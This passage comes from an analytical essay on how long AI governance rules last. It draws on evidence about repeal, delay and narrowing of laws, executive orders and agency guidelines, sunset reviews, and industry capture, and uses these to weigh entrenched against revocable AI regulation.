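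Making the pledge binding on Anthropic alone wouldn't have answered the company's objection, since its rivals would still have been free to continue. A law that bound every American developer would have answered much of it, even if Congress could repeal the law by an ordinary vote. The episode is therefore better evidence for preferring laws to voluntary promises than for making laws unusually hard to repeal. But governments face a similar temptation when the rival is another country. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later argued that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could allow another year or two for safety work, but the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that such proposals also come with a promise not to hand the lead to a rival. A government that had slowed AI by law would face heavy pressure to repeal that law if a foreign competitor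 seemed about to take the lead.

### Compliance as an investment

Dixit and Pindyck's point about factories also applies to a permanent testing laboratory, because a company can't recover the cost if the government repeals the testing rule.

Suppose a safety rule requires testing, and a company can either build a laboratory for 12 or hire contractors for 4 a year. The rule may be repealed after the first year, but if it survives that long, it will stay. If the chance of repeal is 50%, hiring contractors for a year and then building only if the rule survives costs 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 on average. That is less than the 12 it costs to build at once, so the company waits. If the chance of repeal is 25%, waiting costs 13 on average, so the company builds at once. Waiting is cheaper only when the chance of repeal is above one in three. If the company waits and contractors do worse tests than a permanent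 laboratory would, the public loses some protection in the first year, even if nobody ever repeals the rule.

In a 1991 paper on economic reform in developing countries, Dani Rodrik found that even moderate doubt about whether a reform will last can act like a heavy tax on investment, so a sensible reform may do damage if people don't expect it to survive. Julio and Yook (2012), in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, studied national elections in 48 countries and found that companies cut investment by an average of 4.8% in election years. Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, found that American companies invest less when newspapers and other sources indicate more policy uncertainty. The effect was stronger for companies whose investments were harder to reverse, as option theory predicts.

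American wind power is a more dramatic example. Congress let a tax credit for wind farms expire in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and renewed it each time. New installations fell by 93% in 2000, 73% in 2002 and 77% in 2004. Merrill Jones Barradale (2010) attributed much of this volatility to uncertainty during contract negotiations, when developers and electricity buyers couldn't agree on a price until they knew whether the credit would return.

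The closest evidence on repeal is Kira Fabrizio's *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (2013). Many American states had required electricity companies to get some of their power from renewable sources. Fabrizio found that these requirements produced less new investment in states that had earlier passed and then repealed a different set of electricity reforms. Companies apparently trusted the new law less because of the earlier reversal. If the same pattern holds for other kinds of regulation, repealing one AI rule may weaken the next.

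These results probably exaggerate the problem for AI rules. A company can choose not to build a wind farm, but it breaks the law if it postpones a legally required test. Expectations matter most for rules with a distant deadline. For example, the companies that had prepared least for the AI Diffusion Rule lost least when it was abandoned. Expectations matter less for a duty to report an accident within a few days, because reporting needs little equipment.

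The prospect of new rules can also create uncertainty. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A company unsure whether a strict AI law is coming may hold back in the same way, so a settled law could sometimes be better for investment than continual argument about one. This argument for stability supports a stable light rule as much as a stable strict one.

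### Kysar's argument against temporary laws

Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, argued in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that Congress should normally pass laws without an expiry date. She was responding to scholars such as Jacob Gersen, who had defended temporary laws as a good way to act under uncertainty because legislators can revisit them when they know more.

Kysar doubted that legislators use expiry dates to test policies. Most of her examples come from tax law, where Congress has often passed measures for a year or two and then repeatedly renewed them. Each expiry gives legislators another chance to collect campaign contributions from businesses that want the measure to continue, and gives those businesses a reason to keep paying lobbyists. An expiry date also makes a tax cut look cheaper than it is, because the official estimate counts its cost only until that date. The uncertainty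 over renewal makes it hard for people to plan. Congress introduced a tax credit for research in 1981 as a temporary measure and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015, and it is doubtful that legislators needed that long to evaluate it.

A tax credit has beneficiaries who will lobby to renew it. An AI safety rule mostly costs the companies it covers, and the people it protects may not know they benefit. If the rule expires automatically, its opponents only need to keep Congress from acting, which is usually easy. Kysar's conclusion may therefore apply more strongly to safety rules than to the tax measures she studied.

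Her argument still supports less than full entrenchment, because an ordinary majority can repeal a law that has no expiry date. She shows the drawbacks of making a law expire unless legislators renew it, which is compatible with letting them repeal it when they have a reason. Gersen's point also holds if a review produces real evidence, but a yearly renewal under pressure from lobbyists is unlikely to do so.

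### Knowing which rule to entrench

All of these arguments assume that the entrenched rule is the right one. That assumption can seem unimportant when the possible catastrophe is large. If a good rule prevents a loss of 1,000 and a bad one causes a loss of only 10, an entrenched rule is worth adopting even when the chance that it is good is just above 1%.

But a bad rule may also make a catastrophe more likely. Some people want to forbid companies from publishing the weights of powerful models, because terrorists could use them. Others, as in Ball's example, think open models may be needed to stop a few companies from becoming too powerful. Each side can describe the other's preferred rule as a disaster. If the loss from a mistake is 1,000 in either direction, the large numbers no longer favor entrenchment, and an entrenched rule again needs a better than even chance of being right, as in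 the earlier worked example.

Knowing the right goal may not be enough either, as Gan's model shows. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1%, and to delay progress by no more than 12 months so that a foreign rival can't catch up. It must commit to both before it knows how productive safety research will be.

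Most of Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and are judgments rather than measurements. Without further safety research, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed productivity, a developer that used all its computing power for safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. Full-speed development takes 18 months, and the permitted delay extends the limit to 30, so the two promises may be compatible.

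The two promises certainly can't both hold if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. At half the assumed productivity, the developer would need about 34 months of nothing but safety research, longer than the whole period allows. A regulator that had entrenched both promises would then have to break one. If it had entrenched only the ceiling, the delay could grow until the rival took the lead, and if it had entrenched only the limit on delay, development would go ahead at whatever level of danger remained.

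The possible benefit is very large. In one policy Gan studies, productivity is just high enough for the plan to work, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. In exchange, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Many people would accept that if they believed the numbers, and would want to keep the policy from being reversed after the next election. But nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. Without at least a reliable lower bound, a government can't know whether anyone could keep the promises it is about to make permanent.

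## How often rules are undone in practice

The objection that governance gains vanish and the reply that governments can withdraw their mistakes both assume that governments undo rules fairly often. If governments seldom repeal anything, a good rule keeps most of its value, but the power to withdraw a bad one is worth little. If reviewers in the worked example repeal only 10% of bad rules and 5% of good ones, a rule with a 60% chance of being good is worth 20.8 if it is revocable and 20 if it is entrenched. With a 40% chance, the revocable rule is worth −16.8, so there is no longer a case for trying a doubtful rule.

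### Close referendums since 1900

The longest record comes from Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, who tracked what happened to more than 800 US state policies that had faced close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints the study's abstract.

Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, using only votes that ended within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which is usually 50%. Comparing all policies that passed with all that failed would mislead, since a popular policy is more likely both to win its vote and to survive. A measure with 50.4% of the vote and one with 49.6% have almost the same support, and bad weather on election day could have reversed either result. Across hundreds of such measures, the narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike on average in everything except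 the result, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of passing. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design* because they look for a sudden jump at the threshold.

Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in effect 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of policies that had narrowly passed were in effect, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed, which states had adopted later. Losing 20% over a century is a loss of about 0.2% a year. At 5% a year, the lowest rate in the earlier table of repeal rates, fewer than 1% of rules would remain after a century.

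The gap between the shares of narrowly passed and narrowly rejected policies in place starts at 100 percentage points on the day of the vote and shrinks by about 60 points over the century. Roughly 20 points of that decline come from winning policies that are no longer in place, and 40 from losing policies that states later adopted. So a narrow victory loses more of its value because the policy would have come anyway than because somebody undoes it. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method on local votes to preserve land and found that places where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed.

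A successful campaign achieves less, and so deserves less credit, if the measure's supporters would have tried again after a defeat. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of a successful campaign would be about 60 points if nobody else ever tried, assuming that winning on a first attempt has the same effect as winning on a later one.

Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention. A policy usually gets onto the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and the supporters of a defeated measure and the opponents of a successful one both turn to other things. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built up their own support over time. Many policies therefore stay in place, or stay off the books, for reasons unrelated to what voters now want. This weakens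 Listokin's argument, which depends on someone noticing a failed policy and dropping it.

Persistence did not vary with Freitas-Groff's rating of a policy's impact or with official predictions of its effect on the budget, which suggests that it is not limited to trivial laws. It was also similar across subjects and political leanings. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger.

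The sample covers only some states, has few cases on any one subject, and consists of policies that divided voters almost evenly. A more popular policy would probably have passed eventually. In a simulation for a later version of the paper, the effect after a century was about 25% smaller for policies with more than 55% support. The hundred-year figure also has to come from votes held early in the twentieth century, on policies that had little in common with rules for AI.

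Laws made by referendum may be unusually hard to undo. California's legislature, for example, generally can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative unless the voters agree or the initiative allows it. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in state and congressional legislation and in referendums abroad. But those samples were smaller, and proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. In the data, a policy counts as in place if some version of it is, even a much weaker one.

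### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, examined US executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. She argued that how long an order lasts depends partly on its features and partly on the later political climate. Her later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, reports that presidents eventually altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31% of all orders, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. They altered fewer when they faced an opposing Congress or high public disapproval.

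Many revocations are housekeeping. Lowande and Poznansky point out in *Executive Action that Lasts* that President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once in 1986, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These made up about 23% of the revocations in the 2017 study. Lowande and Poznansky also corrected errors in the data and found that many of the estimated political effects changed size or even direction with different control variables. The result that held up best was that presidents are more likely to revoke orders from presidents they disagree with.

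In their own data, presidents revoked about a quarter of the nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and early 2021. An average order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and the chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the successor came from the other party. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee report that successors had reversed only 508 of the 4,244 orders signed by presidents from Truman to Obama, or about 12%. They attribute no more than 64 reversals to any president, so their count evidently leaves out most of Reagan's in 1986.

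These averages are probably too low for a major AI order, because most executive orders are routine administration. Pfiffner and Lee note that the few that set policy tend to keep changing. On government secrecy, Carter replaced Nixon's order with one that required more openness, Reagan tightened the rules again, and Clinton loosened them.

Whether an order is revoked also depends on the kind of action it requires. Lowande and Poznansky separated orders that release, move, alter or designate government property or staff, because a successor can't easily reverse the results. Presidents revoked 21% of these and 30% of the others. In 2015 President Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles that the federal government had given to local police. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the vehicles didn't return to circulation because the Defense Department had chosen to scrap most of the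 recalled equipment. In Michigan, old vehicles ended up as targets at a National Guard facility. By contrast, revoking an instruction to collect quarterly reports stops the reports.

An order might also last by creating supporters. In the formal model in *Persistent unilateral action*, a sympathetic president can strengthen a weak interest group, which then softens opposition to the policy. AI auditors could become such a group, but only if a rule lasts long enough for them to build a business on it. Freitas-Groff did not find that policies build their own support, which is some evidence against relying on this, although that study covered a different kind of law.

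### Federal programmes and the Affordable Care Act

In 2010, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell published a study of how long federal programmes last. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the study covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 1% chance of ending and a 4–5% chance of either ending or changing into something else. At those rates, about 90% of programmes would still exist after ten years, and 60–66% would have neither ended nor changed into something else.

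Programmes were more vulnerable when a different party took control of Congress, especially if the new majority was ideologically far from the Congress that had created them. After about a decade they became harder to change, partly because outside groups and agency staff had formed around them and defended them.

Like Kysar's tax credits, spending programmes have beneficiaries who will fight for them, so AI safety rules might be undone more often than these programmes are. But Congress has to keep funding a programme, while a rule that mainly binds private companies can stay in force on a small enforcement budget. The 1% rate is a reasonable starting point for a statute, but the rate for AI laws could easily be higher or lower by a factor of two or more.

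A law can also survive while losing much of its content. Scheffler (2024) calls the lost parts of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, its "ghosts". Congress or the courts repealed or scaled back several of the Act's most consequential provisions, some before they had taken effect. For example, Congress twice postponed a tax on expensive employer health plans and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it. Scheffler attributes the ghosts partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which lawmakers get a law passed by accepting that parts of it will be easier to undo. A legislator who accepts a late start date to win votes for an AI bill may be making such a tradeoff.

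### The ban on supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, mainly because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The agency wrote the ban as a speed limit rather than a noise limit, so it also applied to any future aircraft quiet enough not to disturb people. Critics said this discouraged companies from designing such aircraft. Defenders could answer that the booms were a real nuisance and that nobody had yet shown that an airliner could avoid them.

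The ban survived seven changes of party in the White House. After the eighth, in June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it within 180 days and set an interim standard based on noise.

Any earlier administration could have begun a repeal through ordinary rulemaking. But for most of that time no American company had a supersonic airliner to sell and few voters thought about the subject, which fits Freitas-Groff's account of fading attention. Because this rule was picked for having lasted, it isn't evidence of how often agency rules last, but it does show that a rule can stay in force for 52 years without much agreement about its merits. It also shows that a number chosen for one generation of machines can easily remain in force after those machines are gone. A computation threshold in an AI rule could remain in the same way if people stopped arguing about it.

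### Repeal, delay and narrowing in AI law

So far, AI rules have been repealed, delayed and narrowed. Repeal ends a legal duty. Delay keeps the duty but postpones its starting date. Narrowing also keeps the duty, but reduces its requirements, the number of companies it covers or the penalties for violating it. Counting all of these as repeals would overstate how fragile AI law is, while counting only formal repeals would understate it.

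Executive action has been the least durable. Besides the 2023 order, Trump revoked President Biden's January 2025 order on building AI data centres, which had lasted about six months. But Biden had left in place the two main AI orders from Trump's first term, on research and on federal agencies' own use of AI, so two of these four orders survived a change of party. If each had faced a 15% chance of revocation, two or more would be revoked about one time in nine. That is only weak evidence that AI orders are more likely to be revoked than other orders, especially as the same president revoked both. In April 2025, Trump's budget office also replaced Biden's detailed guidance on agencies' use of AI, but the new version still required chief AI officers and extra checks on high-impact uses.

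The European Union has loosened its AI rules mostly by delaying them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so the amendment took about eight months, although Kolt and colleagues had expected the Act to be difficult to amend.

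Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 legislators delayed it to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026, about seven weeks before the new date, the governor signed a milder replacement. The original duty to guard against discrimination therefore never took effect. Although the replacement formally repealed the Act, in substance it was a severe narrowing, because companies still have to notify people.

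New York narrowed the RAISE Act, its law on the most capable AI models, as part of the deal that got it signed. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. The same deal created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

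| Rule | Legal form | What happened | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order on AI safety | Executive order | Trump revoked it after just under 15 months | Repeal |
| January 2025 order on data centres | Executive order | Trump revoked it after about six months | Repeal |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Agency rule | The agency dropped it before companies had to comply | Repeal in practice |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Statute | The EU moved the start by 16 months for some systems and 12 for others | Delay |
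| Colorado AI Act | Statute | Legislators delayed it, then replaced it with a milder law | Delay, then narrowing |
| New York RAISE Act | Statute | Legislators cut the fines and added an oversight office | Mostly narrowing |

All three statutes were weakened or delayed before the duties in question applied to anyone, as was the Affordable Care Act's health plan tax. Before a duty takes effect, few companies have spent money on compliance that they would want to protect, and nobody has seen the duty do any good. The AI Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the EU did not postpone either when it postponed the high-risk duties to 2027. But opponents also fight hardest against the most expensive duties, so expense rather than a late start may have made the other duties vulnerable.

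A delay can be as bad as a repeal for someone who expects the danger to arrive before the new date. But the high-risk duties mostly address harms that continue from year to year, such as unfair hiring, so the loss is closer to 16 months of benefit.

### Whether prominence makes AI laws less durable

If laws last because people forget about them, AI laws may not last as long. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less if they had received more news coverage before the election season or directly affected more people, although the difference was not dramatic. AI is constantly in the news, and the companies that AI laws cover will not lose interest after a vote the way opponents of an ordinary ballot measure often do. AI laws are also young, and if they behave like federal programmes, nearly all are still in their most vulnerable decade.

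But Freitas-Groff measured persistence as the gap between policies that passed and policies that failed, and attention can shrink that gap by helping opponents repeal a law or by helping supporters revive a proposal that lost. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. Government testing of new models returned in 2026 in a voluntary form. Attention may therefore reduce the value of winning any particular fight without making AI regulation as a whole less likely to survive.

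Many voters may worry about AI, but very few could say what a developer has to report under SB 53. Companies and their lobbyists have more influence over details the public isn't watching, which suggests that such a law is more likely to be narrowed than openly repealed.

Suppose that prominence doubles the rates for federal programmes, to a 2% chance of termination and an 8–10% chance of termination or major change each year. A new AI law would then have about an 82% chance of lasting ten years, but only a 35–43% chance of lasting that long without a major change. Doubling is only a guess, since nobody has measured the true multiplier. The multiplier would have to be much larger to bring a statute's chance of termination close to the 25% a year assumed in the arithmetic of repeal.

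### Separate discounts for orders and statutes

At the 25% rate, a rule had to be about 4.2 times as protective as a permanent technical result. This multiple varies widely with the rule's legal form.

Whether a disputed executive order survives depends more on changes of party in the White House than on how many years pass. The White House changed parties after 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024. If a president from the other party always revokes the order and a president from the same party always keeps it, the order has about a 42% chance of surviving each inauguration. The five years after signing will include one inauguration, or two if the president signs the order in the last year of a term.

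| Type of rule | Assumption | In force at the end of year five | How many times as protective it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed executive order | One inauguration | 42% | 2.4 |
| Disputed executive order | Two inaugurations | 18% | 5.6 |
| Statute | 1% chance of termination a year | 95% | 1.05 |
| Statute on a prominent subject | 2% chance of termination a year | 90% | 1.1 |
| Statute on a prominent subject, counting any major change as a total loss | 9% chance of termination or change a year | 62% | 1.6 |

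The last row is too pessimistic, since a changed law usually keeps some of its value and may even become stronger. The table omits agency rules because there is no good estimate of how often they are undone. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted about four months and the supersonic ban more than half a century, so how long an agency rule lasts probably depends on whether it has taken effect and whether anyone powerful still wants it gone.

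Applying a single discount to all "policy" would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of these forms. A funder who applied the 25% rate to a statute would undervalue it by a factor of about four. A funder who treated a disputed order like a statute would expect at least twice as much protection in year five as the order is likely to give.

These figures apply only to rules that already exist. A president can sign an order in an afternoon, but a bill may never pass. If an advocate has a 90% chance of obtaining an order that faces one inauguration, the order has about a 38% chance of being in force at the end of year five. If a bill with the same content has a 20% chance of passing and then a 90% chance of lasting, its chance of being in force is 18%. The advocate would do better with the order, although it is much easier to undo.

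## Who controls revision, and whether it corrects mistakes

Counting repeals shows how long rules last, but not whether governments repealed the right ones. In the worked example, the power to withdraw a rule added value only if reviewers were clearly more likely to repeal a bad rule than a good one. Real reviewers vary widely in this respect. A committee of biologists with new laboratory results and a president who dislikes his predecessor's orders can both withdraw a rule, but they have different information and motives.

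### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. They agreed on precautions at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these into guidelines in June 1976.

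*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes how the guidelines set required levels of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment meant the safety features of the laboratory, and biological containment meant using organisms that could hardly survive outside it. A standing Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee of scientists and laypeople oversaw the guidelines, along with committees at the research institutions.

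By 1978 the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA research looked unnecessarily restrictive, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The NIH relaxed them that December. The new version also suggested shifting the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions (*Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). Later revisions exempted some types of experiment, cut duplicate reviews and decentralised the administration (*Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*). By 1982, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* dates the winding down of the committee's original work to that year. The NIH loosened the guidelines again in April 1982 but kept them mandatory, as the committee had recommended.

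Researchers could test part of the danger directly. In one experiment they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria didn't infect the mice, although some of the recombinant material caused weak infections when injected without the bacteria. Critics replied that even a weak infection by a new route deserved attention. The results appeared in 1979, so they can't fully explain the 1978 revision, which relied more on the recommendations of an expert meeting at Ascot in England.

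The guidelines were also easy to change because they weren't in a statute. Congress considered several bills, but its members were divided and passed none. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, feared conflicting local restrictions or an inflexible national law, and insisted instead on guidelines that scientists would follow out of professional duty and fear of losing their grants. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded laboratories at first, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

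This is the best example of revision that followed evidence, but the people who relaxed the rules were close to the people the rules restricted. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how European biologists and the NIH coordinated to loosen the American guidelines. The historian Susan Wright has argued that scientific and commercial interests shaped the consensus that the risks were small. The later safety record suggests that the consensus was right about ordinary laboratory work, but it can't show whether the same scientists would have tightened the rules as promptly if the mice had fallen ill. There is some evidence that they would accept more oversight, since in 1983 a working group recommended that the committee help oversee the first attempts to transfer genes into people.

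An AI regulator would have a harder job than the NIH did. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* stayed much the same from year to year, so a reassuring experiment in 1978 was still informative in 1982. A reassuring test of one AI model is much weaker evidence about its successor. The NIH could also cut off a scientist's grant, but the largest AI developers don't depend on government research money.

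### Sunset reviews in the American states

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976. Under such a law, an agency or licensing board ceases to exist on a set date unless the legislature renews it, usually after a review. Common Cause, a citizens' group, had promoted the idea as a way to remove boards that served the professions they regulated. About 36 states had adopted sunset laws by the early 1980s, but Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that about a third of them had since repealed or suspended theirs.

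In 1982 Common Cause counted about 1,500 reviews. Legislatures had terminated roughly one agency in five and modified about a third, far more change than among federal programmes, which end at a rate of 1% a year. But many of the terminated bodies were small or inactive, and ending an agency may only move its duties elsewhere. Texas, which has one of the most active systems, has abolished about 40 agencies outright since 1978 and merged about 50 others or transferred their functions.

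States have been much less willing to abolish the rules themselves. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in forty years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. People who hold a licence have a strong reason to defend the requirement, because it keeps out competitors. They attend the review, while customers who pay slightly more for a haircut usually don't.

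A state can also repeal a useful rule by mistake. Colorado let its licensing of funeral directors lapse in the early 1980s and was later the only state without it. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies in a building used by a Colorado funeral home, and in 2024 the legislature voted to restore licensing. Licensing might not have prevented the crime, and the state may have been better off without it for most of those years. But if the repeal was a mistake, the state took about four decades to correct it, and did so only after a scandal.

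The federal government has more experience reviewing rules that don't expire. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* reports that nine agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study looked at hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies, up to 2014, and found that agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text in 90% of them. Frazier also cites savings from particular changes, such as $2.5 billion over five years from matching American chemical labels to the international standard.

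Frazier infers that if so many carefully prepared rules needed reform, statutes probably do too. The 90% figure doesn't fully support this inference, because clarifying a sentence isn't the same as correcting a harmful rule, and agencies may choose to review the rules they already want to change. The contrast between the two periods is more useful. Agencies with similar duties to review their rules got very different results, so requiring a review by law doesn't ensure that anyone will act on its findings.

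### The expiring powers of the Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It gave new expiry dates to the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect between telephones and secret orders for business records. Congress then extended these two and a related power from 2004 several times, often for a year or less and shortly before the deadline.

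The business records power shows why an expiry date may not lead to an informed review. When Congress renewed the power, most of the public and many legislators didn't know that the government was using it to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. A federal oversight board then reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the statute didn't authorise the collection. The power lapsed on 1 June, and the next day Congress renewed it in a form that ended bulk collection.

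The deadline probably helped, because opponents of the programme only had to block a renewal instead of passing a repeal. But Congress had passed up several earlier chances to correct the same policy. The difference in 2015 was that a leak had given legislators new information. In March 2020 the remaining expiring powers lapsed after the House, the Senate and the president failed to agree on a renewal. This happened mainly because of a political dispute over surveillance, not because Congress had finished evaluating the powers.

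AI reporting rules could have the same problem. If companies report only in secret to one agency, then when the law comes up for renewal, legislators may have to take that agency's word that the reports are useful.

### Gersen and Romano on temporary laws

Jacob Gersen, whom Kysar was answering when she argued for lasting laws, described the advantages of expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). An expiry date gives legislators a chance to learn, and if fear distorted their first decision, it lets them reconsider in a calmer period. An agency that has to ask for its powers again also has a reason to give the legislature information it might otherwise withhold.

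The Patriot Act is a difficult case for the last of these arguments, because agencies that want a renewal have a reason to supply favourable information and may leave out facts that would lead a legislator to vote against it. Gersen's argument works better when the legislature has another source, such as an independent auditor, or when outsiders can observe the results.

In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), the corporate law scholar Roberta Romano similarly recommended that important financial legislation expire after several years unless Congress reconsidered and re-enacted it. Starting from a more pessimistic view, she argued that major financial laws almost always follow a crisis. Legislators must act quickly, before anyone understands the causes, so they adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared. The American political system then makes the resulting mistakes difficult to repeal.

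One of her main examples was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed almost unanimously after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission had expected its rule on internal controls to cost an average company about $91,000 a year. An early industry survey, mostly of large companies, put the average first-year cost above $4 million. Regulators simplified the auditing standard in 2007, and in 2010 Congress exempted the smallest public companies from the outside audit of those controls. So Congress and the regulators corrected part of the law even though it had no expiry date, but they took years and made the changes that business wanted most.

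In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee, another corporate law scholar, gave the main answer to Romano. He argued that ordinary investors are too numerous and too busy to organise except after a crash, so a crisis may be their only chance to defeat the financial industry. Once prices recover, the public loses interest, but the industry's lobbyists stay and gradually weaken the law. If Coffee is right, a review five years later would come when the law's beneficiaries are least able to defend it.

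Romano and Coffee describe nearly the same sequence of events but disagree about when legislators are more likely to make mistakes. Romano expects mistakes during the crisis, because people are frightened and know little, while Coffee expects them afterwards, because only one side is still paying attention. Both problems could affect an AI law passed after a disaster. A later review would have better evidence, but fewer people would be willing to contest companies' claims about it.

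### Capture at adoption and capture at review

If an industry captures a rule when the government adopts it, entrenching the rule protects the industry for as long as the rule lasts. American airline regulation is the standard example. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines and approved none. A majority in Congress could have ended this system at any time, but the system protected the established airlines for forty years. Congress ended most of it in 1978, partly because airlines that flew only within Texas or California, outside the Board's control, charged much lower fares.

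In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects AI laws to favour the largest technology companies. A company that stands to gain a lot from a rule will work hard to get it, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. If compliance requires a large legal department, the rule may also keep out smaller rivals.

The same imbalance affects reviews of good rules. Suppose a safety rule costs five companies a total of $100 million a year and brings 300 million people $150 million a year in benefits, or 50 cents each. A review decides whether to keep the rule for another five years. Repeal would save the companies $500 million over that period, so a $20 million campaign is worth paying for if it raises the chance of repeal by more than four percentage points. Few people would spend an afternoon defending a rule that brings them 50 cents a year, even though its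 total benefits exceed its costs.

If the rule were permanent, companies would still lobby, and they would have a reason to spend more before adoption, when the whole future of the rule is at stake. Regular reviews offer a chance to undo the damage if companies write the first version, but they give companies another chance to influence the rule if the public wins at first and then loses interest. The best choice therefore depends on when opposition to the industry will be strongest, which can differ from one AI rule to another.

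*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from groups whose income AI may threaten, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. Frazier gives a small example from trucking, where federal rules require a driver to place warning triangles near a stopped truck, which a driverless truck can't do. Warning lights on the truck could serve the same purpose, but some unions want to keep the triangle requirement.

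### How AI companies influence policy

The most detailed early evidence on industry influence comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, which excludes both lobbying alone and bad policy that industry had no part in.

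Most of the experts who discussed the content of rules feared capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three interviewees discussed companies using rules to limit competition. One thought AI developers had too few successful products to make this worthwhile, though that reason has weakened since 2024. Another said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars.

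| Channel of influence | Interviews in which experts called it important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Funding and other influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status and reputation | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Controlling information matters most for later reviews. If the company knows how often a model failed a safety test and the reviewer doesn't, the company can present a useful rule as pointless. Setting the agenda can have a similar effect. A review that covers only a rule's costs will favour repeal even if everyone involved is honest.

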